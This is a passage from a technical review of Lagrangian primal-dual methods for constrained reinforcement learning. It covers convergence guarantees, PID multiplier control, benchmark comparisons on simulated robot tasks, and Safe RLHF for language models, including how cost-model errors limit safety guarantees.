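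Updating the Lagrange multiplier slowly may not help even when the environment changes gradually. According to *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026), a drifting constraint level causes a bounded oscillation that no step size can remove entirely. The paper attributes actual instability to a mismatch between the differentiable constraint estimate used to update the policy and the measured costs used to update the multiplier. Separating the timescales of the two updates amplifies the effect of any such mismatch. Algorithms that set the multiplier from undiscounted costs but train the policy on discounted ones have this mismatch built in.

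### Entropy regularisation

Entropy regularisation is the bonus for randomness that gives each price a single best policy and removes the kink in the dual function. At every step, the agent receives τ times the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s). The entropy is zero for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy at a fixed price is then

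π(a|s) ∝ exp( Q(s,a)/τ )

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, including future bonuses. This policy changes smoothly with the price.

With τ = 0.1, the two-speed machine's best policy runs fast with probability 0.76 when the multiplier is 0.6 and with probability 0.35 when it is 0.8. Without the bonus, these probabilities were 1 and 0. Dual descent with the same step size of 0.25 now converges. The multiplier is 0.757 after six updates and settles at about 0.758, where the best policy runs fast with probability 4/9 and is exactly the optimal stationary policy. The bonus doesn't reduce the reward here because every policy for this machine that has a cost of 0.8 has a reward of 2.6. In general, it can reduce the reward by an amount proportional to τ.

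Reducing τ limits this loss but makes the policy more sensitive to the price, because the machine's best policy goes from mostly fast to mostly slow over a range of prices whose width is roughly proportional to τ. Dual descent settles only if the step size η is below about 5.6τ. With τ = 0.01, the limit is 0.056, so a step size of 0.25 makes the price oscillate again. High accuracy therefore requires a small τ, small price steps and many rounds. Lu and colleagues prove that dual descent with entropy regularisation alone needs about 1/ε⁴ policy updates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

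### Regularising the price

Adding (μ/2)λ² to the dual function reduces this number to about 1/ε². The price update becomes

λ ← max( 0, (1 − ημ)λ + η(J_c(π) − d) )

so the price shrinks by a small fraction in each round before the overspend is added. Errors made in earlier rounds shrink with it, whereas in the plain update they accumulate.

The drawback is that the final policy slightly exceeds the budget d, because the multiplier λ now settles where J_c(π) − d = μλ. For the machine with μ = 0.01, the policy exceeds the budget by about 0.008. Ding and colleagues show that tightening the budget by a small margin can remove such a violation from the final policy.

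Without this second regulariser, Lu and colleagues average the prices from all rounds and solve for the best policy at the average price. Prices are much easier to average than policies. A running mean takes almost no memory, and because the dual function is convex, its value at the average price is no higher than its average value over the rounds. With entropy regularisation, a nearly optimal price also gives a nearly optimal policy, so this last step avoids the scalarisation fallacy.

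The method so far uses an inner loop to solve an MDP almost exactly for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. Lu and colleagues replace this inner loop with a single natural policy gradient step from the previous policy. If the multiplier has changed only slightly, the best policy has too, so one step is enough to track it. This single-loop method needs about 1/ε⁵ updates.

Solving the first MDP accurately before starting the loop improves this to 1/ε^3.5. Once the policy is close to optimal for the current multiplier, each policy step roughly squares the remaining error, so a good start keeps later errors small. With K policy steps per multiplier step, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, which is 3.5 for one step, 2.75 for two and about 2.4 for three. Most of the benefit of a full inner loop therefore comes from the first few steps.

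### Optimistic updates

In optimistic methods, each player anticipates the other's next move by updating with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, instead of the current gradient. If the gradient has been changing steadily, this estimates its next value.

The effect appears in a game where one player chooses a number x to minimise xy and the other chooses a number y to maximise it. The saddle point is x = y = 0. When both players take ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1, their distance from the saddle point grows by 0.5% per step and doubles about every 139 steps. With optimistic steps of the same size, the distance eventually shrinks by 0.5% per step and halves about every 137 steps.

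Changing only the multiplier update does not guarantee convergence in general, although it would let the policy use any standard learning algorithm. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that in some games, one optimistic player and one ordinary player never converge. In the game above, such a pair circles the saddle point.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) seems to conflict with this, because it explains why making only the multiplier's update optimistic stabilises training in practice. The difference is partly in the order of updates. The paper's method updates the multiplier first and then the primal variables using the new multiplier, whereas x and y in the circling example are updated simultaneously. If y instead takes an optimistic step first and x then takes an ordinary step using the new y, the distance to the saddle point again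 shrinks by about 0.5% per step.

In a CMDP, if we ignore the clip at zero, the optimistic multiplier equals the ordinary multiplier λ plus η times the latest constraint violation, J_c(π) − d. A policy that responds to λ + η(J_c(π) − d) follows the gradient of an augmented Lagrangian, which includes a quadratic penalty on the violation. Control engineers call adding a term for the current error proportional–integral control.

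Ding and colleagues make both players optimistic and prove that the policy itself converges linearly, meaning the bound on its error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The number of steps then grows only with a power of log(1/ε). But the theorem requires that the share of time spent in each state be the same for all optimal policies, and that every state have a positive probability at the start. Depending on the problem's constants, the factor may also be extremely close to 1.

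*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses optimistic updates to train language models on human preferences under constraints. The training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, so each value of the Lagrange multiplier has a unique best policy. The paper argues that standard primal-dual updates can still fail to converge because the Lagrangian remains linear in the multiplier. The machine example is consistent with this at τ = 0.01, where the best policy is unique but a step size of 0.25 is too large.

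### Comparing the guarantees

The main alternative to regularisation and optimism is the augmented Lagrangian. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that it also leads to a single good policy. The table compares how many policy updates these methods need when there are finitely many states, ignoring logarithmic factors in the polynomial rates. "Coverage" means that every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state.

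| Method | Structure | Updates for accuracy ε | Needs coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, both variables regularised | single loop | 1/ε⁶ | sources disagree |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | single loop | a power of log(1/ε) | yes |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | nested | 1/ε⁶ | yes |
| Lu and colleagues, both variables regularised | nested | 1/ε² | no |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per price step | single loop | 1/ε⁵ | no |
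| Lu and colleagues, the same with an accurate first policy | single loop | 1/ε^3.5 | no |

Papers disagree about whether the regularised method of Ding and colleagues needs a starting distribution that covers the states. Ding and colleagues write that it does not, and their theorem assumes only Slater's condition, but Lu and colleagues list it among the methods that need such coverage.

Coverage is a strong requirement. A robot that always starts from its charging dock does not satisfy it, and neither does the two-speed machine, which always starts in Working. The main advance in the October 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues is that it removes this requirement. An earlier nested method by Ying and colleagues (2022) already achieved 1/ε², but it required coverage and used a more complicated price update. In Lu and colleagues' comparison of methods for finitely many states, the only earlier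 rate for several constraints without coverage was 1/ε¹⁰, for problems with a fixed horizon.

For ε = 0.01, the rates 1/ε², 1/ε^3.5 and 1/ε⁶ correspond to ten thousand, ten million and a trillion updates. These numbers leave out constants that depend on the discount factor, the slack and the number of actions, so they do not predict running times. They are also upper bounds, so a method may do much better. The optimistic method has the best rate in the table, but its constants could make it slower than the others at any accuracy needed in practice.

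The meaning of "last iterate" is also open to some argument. Ding and colleagues distinguish methods whose own sequence of policies converges, such as theirs, from those that obtain the final policy from a separate subroutine. The method of Lu and colleagues has a single loop, but it still ends with a short extra solve at the final Lagrange multiplier. The distinction makes little difference to an operator who wants one policy to deploy. It matters more if the agent is already operating while it learns, because its performance then also depends on the policies used along the way.

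Lu and colleagues compared their single-loop method with five others on two small grid tasks, with 21 and 25 states. It approached the optimal reward and the constraint fastest, without oscillating. But every state was equally likely at the start, so the experiments did not test the method where coverage fails. The step sizes came from a search over several values, not from the theorem.

The guarantees weaken when there are too many states to treat separately. Lu and colleagues keep the rate of 1/ε^3.5 for policies built from a fixed set of features of the states and actions, but only if these features can represent the values of actions to within about ε⁴, or about one in ten thousand for ε = 0.1. The corresponding error is about ε⁸ for the regularised method of Ding and colleagues and ε¹⁶ for the augmented Lagrangian method. Few practical feature sets are likely to meet these conditions.

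## How well do Lagrangian methods work with neural networks?

When the policy is a neural network, a Lagrangian algorithm improves it a little from a batch of simulated runs, estimates its cost from the same runs and adjusts the multiplier. It works this way because it can neither find the best policy at each multiplier nor measure a policy's cost exactly. In simulated robot tasks, this usually brings the average cost close to the budget, but individual training runs often miss it, and no single rule for adjusting the multiplier is best on every task. Researchers also use the method to train language models to be helpful while keeping harm within a limit. In that setting, the best policy at each multiplier has a simple formula, and the main difficulty is measuring harm.

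### From PPO to PPO-Lagrangian

Many of these experiments build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO trains a policy network, which gives the action probabilities in each state, and a value network, which predicts future reward. After each batch of runs, it uses the value network to estimate the advantage of every action taken. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but clips each change so that the new policy stays close to the old one.

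The Lagrangian version adds a second value network, which predicts future cost. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Compare the average cost of an episode, Ĵ_c, with the budget, and replace λ with max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)).
3. Estimate each action's advantage for reward, A_r, with one value network and its advantage for cost, A_c, with the other.
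4. Update the policy as in ordinary PPO, using the combined advantage (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ).

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. They used it to test PPO-Lagrangian and similar methods, and found that simple Lagrangian methods were competitive with more complicated ones.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy's steps at a reasonable size. At λ = 4, reward has a weight of 0.2 and cost a weight of 0.8, instead of 1 and 4. Without the division, a much larger λ could change the network so much in one step that learning fails. The division doesn't affect which policy is best at a given λ. The two value networks stay separate so that their estimates remain valid when λ changes.

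Estimation errors cause problems that the theory for exact values doesn't cover. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* attributes much of the instability to inaccurate cost estimates early in training. These estimates push the policy towards poor actions, and the multiplier is then updated using the wrong costs. The problem is worse for off-policy algorithms, which learn from data that earlier policies collected.

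### A learned price in 2018

Tessler and colleagues introduced reward constrained policy optimisation, an early deep-learning version of the method, in 2018. It uses a single value network for the scalarised reward. The value network learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The value network learns a discounted penalty, but the multiplier is updated using the constraint itself, which may be an average over the episode.

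The convergence theorem is weaker than those for small CMDPs. It guarantees only that the policy is feasible, and it assumes that every local minimum of the discounted penalty is feasible. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a robot with a limit on average motor torque. Applying no torque always satisfies this limit, so the assumption is reasonable if gradient descent can reach that policy from any starting point.

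In the torque experiments, the learned multiplier kept three of the six robots within the 25% limit, and the other three exceeded it by up to 1.7 percentage points. It restricted torque more than necessary on the Ant robot, with average torque of only 15.2% and a reward of 1,032, compared with 36.7% and 1,313 without a penalty.

### Treating the multiplier as a controller

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the usual multiplier update is what engineers call integral control. Because it adds up past overspends, it reacts late. They replaced it with a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering:

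λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D δ)

Here Δ = Ĵ_c − d is the current overspend. I is the running sum of Δ, which never falls below zero, and δ is the increase in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term:

- The proportional term K_P Δ responds to an overspend at once and disappears as soon as the cost is back at the budget, which damps oscillation.
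- The integral term K_I I removes a persistent overspend, because it keeps growing until the overspend is gone.
- The derivative term K_D δ raises the price when cost is rising, even if it is still below the budget. This helps to prevent overshoot.

With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary update.

Suppose that in each round on the two-speed machine, the multiplier is updated first and the policy then takes a natural policy gradient step with step size α = 1. Near the saddle point, integral control with K_I = 0.1 makes the cost swing above and below 0.8 about once every 33 rounds, and the swings hardly grow or shrink. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.1 makes the size of the swings halve every 38 rounds. Raising K_P to 1 removes the swings, and the error halves every four or five rounds.

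The integral term is still necessary. With only the proportional term and K_P = 1, the multiplier equals the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. The required multiplier is 0.75, so the machine's cost would settle at 1.55 instead of the limit of 0.8.

In Stooke and colleagues' 2020 experiments on Safety Gym, proportional control had much the same effect. The hardest tasks used Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. On one of them, the ordinary method oscillated at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and adding K_P = 1 removed most of the oscillation. Increasing K_I also removed most of it, but made the multiplier jump between extremes and reduced the reward. In all four environments they studied, proportional control reduced the total constraint violation during training over a wide range of K_I. Each result averaged four runs, and they chose the constants by hand.

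They also addressed the problem that the right multiplier depends on the units of reward. If all rewards are ten times as large, λ* is ten times as large too, and a controller tuned for the old rewards responds too weakly. They multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. In a simple navigation task, learning was then almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

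### Eight tasks and 2,480 runs

Later experiments gave less clear results. In the March 2026 version of their study, Spoor and colleagues compared fixed multipliers, the ordinary gradient update and a PID controller on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer set of simulated tasks. In four, a small robot navigates around hazards. In the other four, a walking or running robot must move as fast as possible but incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit.

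For each of the eight tasks, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They also trained all three methods at two cost limits, choosing the fixed multiplier for each limit from the earlier results. They ran every setting ten times with different random seeds, for 35 million steps per run, for a total of 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs. The experiments took about 57,000 processor-core hours.

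The runs with fixed multipliers gave a curve of return against cost for each task, and the curves had very different shapes:

- On Circle, return rises steeply with cost up to about 20 and then hardly at all, so a limit of 10 matters much more than a limit of 50.
- On Button, the slope is roughly constant.
- On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again.

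The Hopper curve can't be the true reward–budget curve, which is always concave. The flat part must come from imperfect training, noise or the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied.

The next table gives the average return and cost over the last 5% of training, with return first. Bold marks the highest return among the methods whose average cost met the limit.

| Task | Limit | Fixed | Gradient | PID |
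|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | **43.4 / 3.9** | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | **46.1 / 23.4** |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | **6.6 / 9.1** | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | **0.5 / 7.8** | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | **5.4 / 24.9** |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | **0.6 / 8.9** | 2.0 / 10.7 |
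| Push | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | **5.5 / 20.4** |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | **1,683 / 24.5** | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 428.9 | 1,683 / 357.8 | **1,713 / 347.5** |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | **3,128 / 22.6** | 3,132 / 29.8 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 / 410.2 | **3,400 / 381.7** | 4,089 / 417.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | **2,965 / 16.8** |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | **4,089 / 283.8** | 2,940 / 315.4 | 3,366 / 387.0 |
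| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | **3,332 / 18.6** |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506.3 | **2,727 / 323.5** | 2,204 / 376.7 |

The gradient update is best in seven of the 16 cases, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining case, Goal with a limit of 25, none meets the limit. The best method often changes with the limit on the same task, so a benchmark with a single limit can give a misleading ranking. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several limits, some where the curve is steep and some where it is flat.

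The gradient update meets the limit most often, in 12 of the 16 cases, compared with 9 for each of the other two, and it never exceeds the limit by more than 11%. PID's average cost on Goal with a limit of 10 is almost three times the limit.

But this is a weak test of PID control. Spoor and colleagues used a single setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, which they describe as the most common in practice. With K_P this small, an overspend of 10 adds only 0.001 to the multiplier through the proportional term, too little to have much damping effect. Stooke and colleagues had used values of K_P up to 1. The integral constant is also 350 times smaller than the step size of the gradient update, so slow adjustment may explain some of PID's excess costs.

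The fixed multipliers often gave costs far from the limit. On Circle with a limit of 25, the chosen multiplier gave a cost of only 4.8. Spoor and colleagues attribute this kind of error to smoothing. It may also arise because a small change in the multiplier can move the best policy a long way along a nearly straight part of the curve, as in the two-speed machine. Spoor and colleagues also describe training at λ* as equivalent to solving the constrained problem, which isn't true in general.

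Even when λ is fixed in this study, the effective weight on the cost is λ times a ratio that changes during training, because the training code rescales the cost gradient as Stooke and colleagues proposed. With exact gradients, reward and cost could balance only at λ = 1. The curves therefore show the results of the policies this algorithm finds at each λ, which may differ from the best policy for the reward r − λc.

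Averages also hide large differences between runs. The winning fixed multiplier on HalfCheetah had an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some runs must have exceeded the limit of 400. An operator who trains only one policy can't rely on an average over ten runs. Spoor and colleagues ask whether to train with a stricter limit than the one the policy must meet. This would make a violation less likely, but it would also reduce the reward a lot where the curve is steep.

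### Steadier updates in 2026

Several newer methods try to reduce constraint violations during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts active disturbance rejection control, which treats noise and changes in the policy as a disturbance, estimates that disturbance from recent costs and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. The controller also tracks a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the budget, so it doesn't react sharply when early policies are far over budget. PID control is a special case of this method.

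With all four learning algorithms tested, the new method reduced the share of training during which the cost was over the limit, but the size of the reduction varied considerably. On a task in which a simulated car pushes an object, the share with PPO was 68% for the ordinary update, 62% for PID and 42% for the new method. On a racing-car task with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm, the shares were 71%, 72% and 68%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

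The abstract reports larger reductions, of up to 74% in the rate of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. These match the improvement over PID at the best setting in a test of the controller's constants on the racing-car task. In that test, changing one constant from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%. Every setting had a lower violation rate than PID's 79%, but the method still needs tuning.

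*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, starts from another weakness. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the exact best response is to set λ to zero if the policy is under budget and to its maximum if it is over. The paper replaces this sudden switch with a smooth response to

(average cost) + (average cost weighted towards runs with a high scalarised reward) − d

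The multiplier becomes positive as soon as this sum does. If all runs have the same cost, this happens when that cost reaches half the budget, so the method starts to penalise cost well before the policy exceeds the budget.

On the Ant task with a budget of 25, the share of training updates over budget fell from 38.7% with PPO-Lagrangian to 6.7%, while the final reward stayed about the same, at 3,200 compared with 3,206. On Walker2d, the share fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. The early start doesn't fully explain the improvement, because a simpler variant that also started at half the budget, but didn't adapt to the current average cost, was over budget in 24.8% of updates on Ant. The cost was steadier, but the multiplier's average change per update on Ant was more than ten times as large as with PPO-Lagrangian.

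The paper also reports results on HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see only first-person images. Only the new method met the budget on average in all 18 settings. In each setting, it also earned the highest reward of the methods that met the budget. But the baselines were archived runs, and in one setting the new method earned 19.5 while PPO without any constraint earned 9.7. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so unconstrained PPO must have been far from optimal there. Some of the new method's advantage may therefore come from better training rather than better cost control.

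Both papers compare their own method with baselines that their authors ran or took from archives. Spoor and colleagues offer an outside reference for four tasks with a limit of 25: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. On these tasks, the final rewards of the November method are within about 4% of the best feasible result in the table above, which came from the ordinary gradient update on two tasks and from PID on the other two. The comparison is rough because the studies' training settings differ, but it suggests that better multiplier updates mainly reduce constraint violations during training and do little for the final policy. Reducing violations still matters for a robot that learns in the real world, where each one may do damage.

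### Safe RLHF

Language models usually learn to follow people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward. A single reward has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, a detailed answer to a question about how to commit murder is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful.

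In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model r(x,y) on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model c(x,y) on the harmlessness data, where x is a prompt and y is an answer.

The safety labels give the cost model a zero point. Comparisons alone can't do this, because adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change how they compare. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the model to give harmful answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a zero point by requiring a given improvement over an existing model, so any added number cancels out.

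Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost, set by an adjustable constant. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds. In each round, they trained new reward and cost models on new answers and labels. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these to the training data. Human evaluators judged the final model significantly more helpful and less harmful than the original. Dai and colleagues also found that the learned multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than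 fixed weights did.

### A whole answer as one action

If we treat a whole answer as one action, this is a CMDP with only one step. The prompt is the state, and the starting distribution μ is the distribution of prompts. There is nothing to discount, so J_r and J_c are the averages of r(x,y) and c(x,y). We could also treat each word as an action, but this would describe the same problem because both scores are given only at the end.

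With a single budget and finitely many prompts and answers, the earlier result on randomisation implies that some optimal policy gives a fixed answer to each prompt, with at most one exception. In practice, RLHF prevents this by adding a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model π_ref, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's answers. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

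At a fixed multiplier, the best policy then has an explicit formula:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β ) / Z_λ(x)

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange:

r − λc = β ln(π_λ/π_ref) + β ln Z_λ

Substituting this into the penalised objective shows that any policy π scores, on a given prompt,

β ln Z_λ(x) − β KL(π‖π_λ)

plus λd, which is the same for every policy. The first term doesn't depend on π either, and the divergence is zero only when π = π_λ. The best policy is therefore unique. The penalty has the same effect as the entropy bonus in the previous section, except that it favours the reference model instead of equal probabilities.

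The dual function also has an explicit form:

D(λ) = β E[ln Z_λ(x)] + λd

The slope of the dual function is d minus the average cost of π_λ. As λ rises, the average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost among π_λ's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. The average cost therefore changes smoothly with λ. Huang and colleagues prove that the saddle point is unique if some policy meets all the constraints with slack and no weighted combination of the safety scores depends on the prompt alone.

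The two-speed machine becomes a one-step problem if the policy chooses once between always slow and always fast. Suppose the reference policy chooses always fast 90% of the time and β = 0.1. At λ = 0.75, the two options have the same scalarised reward, so the policy stays at 90% and its expected cost is 1.44. The cost falls to 1.03 at λ = 0.85 and 0.43 at λ = 0.95. The best multiplier is about 0.887, where the policy chooses each option half the time and its expected cost is exactly 0.8. Solving the problem at this fixed multiplier gives the right policy, which it did not do without the divergence penalty.

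Huang and colleagues use this to avoid repeatedly adjusting the multiplier. Z_λ(x) is an average over answers from the reference model, so they can sample answers once, score them and minimise D(λ) before training anything. The language model then needs only one training run, with the reward r − λ*c. The same scores can be reused for other budgets and other values of β. The sampling is the weak point, because when β is small, a few rare answers with high scores can dominate the average, and a modest sample may miss them. Training also introduces error, since a real network won't match π_λ exactly.

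### Extensions since 2025

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the formula for π_λ when the model answers instead of during training, and again finds λ by minimising a function of one variable. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kwon, Moeini and colleagues apply a similar formula to robots and grid worlds. Without retraining the network, they multiply each action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost) and raise λ after an episode that exceeds the budget. This lowered the average cost in all five environments, but also the final return in four.

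Because a conversation continues after one answer, *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models it as a discounted CMDP with no fixed length. Its two algorithms learn from human preferences without a reward model and have convergence guarantees. According to the paper, earlier approaches had only experimental support.

These algorithms estimate gradients by trying slightly altered policies, some of which may be harmful even if the final policy is not. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training, including the altered ones, to meet the constraints, and proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability. This is much stronger than the usual guarantee, which covers only the average of all policies or the final one.

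### What a learned cost model can guarantee

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. Even a model that satisfies the constraint may be harmful, because the constraint limits the cost model's scores rather than harm itself.

Because the scores can be negative, a limit on their average is weaker than the usual limit on expected cost. If 90% of answers score −1 and 10% score +9, the average is zero, although one answer in ten is clearly harmful. When costs are non-negative, a limit on the average also bounds the share of runs with very high cost. When scores can be negative, lowering the scores of safe answers allows more of the answers to be harmful. Scoring harmful answers as 1 and safe ones as 0 would remove this problem, since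 the average would then be the share of answers that the cost model considers harmful.

Errors in the cost model are harder to deal with, because training can make rare errors common. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers to a prompt is harmful, but the cost model gives it the same score as the safe answers. Suppose also that its predicted reward is higher by 1, since harmful answers are often more complete, and that β = 0.1. The formula for π_λ multiplies its probability, relative to the other answers, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so its share of the answers to that prompt rises from 0.1% to about 96%. Raising λ doesn't help, because it penalises the harmful answer no more than the safe ones.

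A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, which limits both this effect and how much the model can improve. With β = 1, the harmful answer's share would be only about 0.3%. The repeated rounds in Safe RLHF address the problem more directly, since annotators label the new model's answers and the next cost model learns from those labels. This can correct errors that the annotators see, but not errors on prompts that nobody has tried.

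Later papers often take the cost model as given. The inference-time method assumes fixed reward and cost models with bounded scores. Huang and colleagues treat a cost model from Dai's team as the ground truth when they illustrate their dual function. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same team's reward and cost models to train Pythia-70m, a language model about a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B. Such results can show that an algorithm meets a limit on the scores, but showing that the answers are less harmful requires human evaluators or another measure not used in training.
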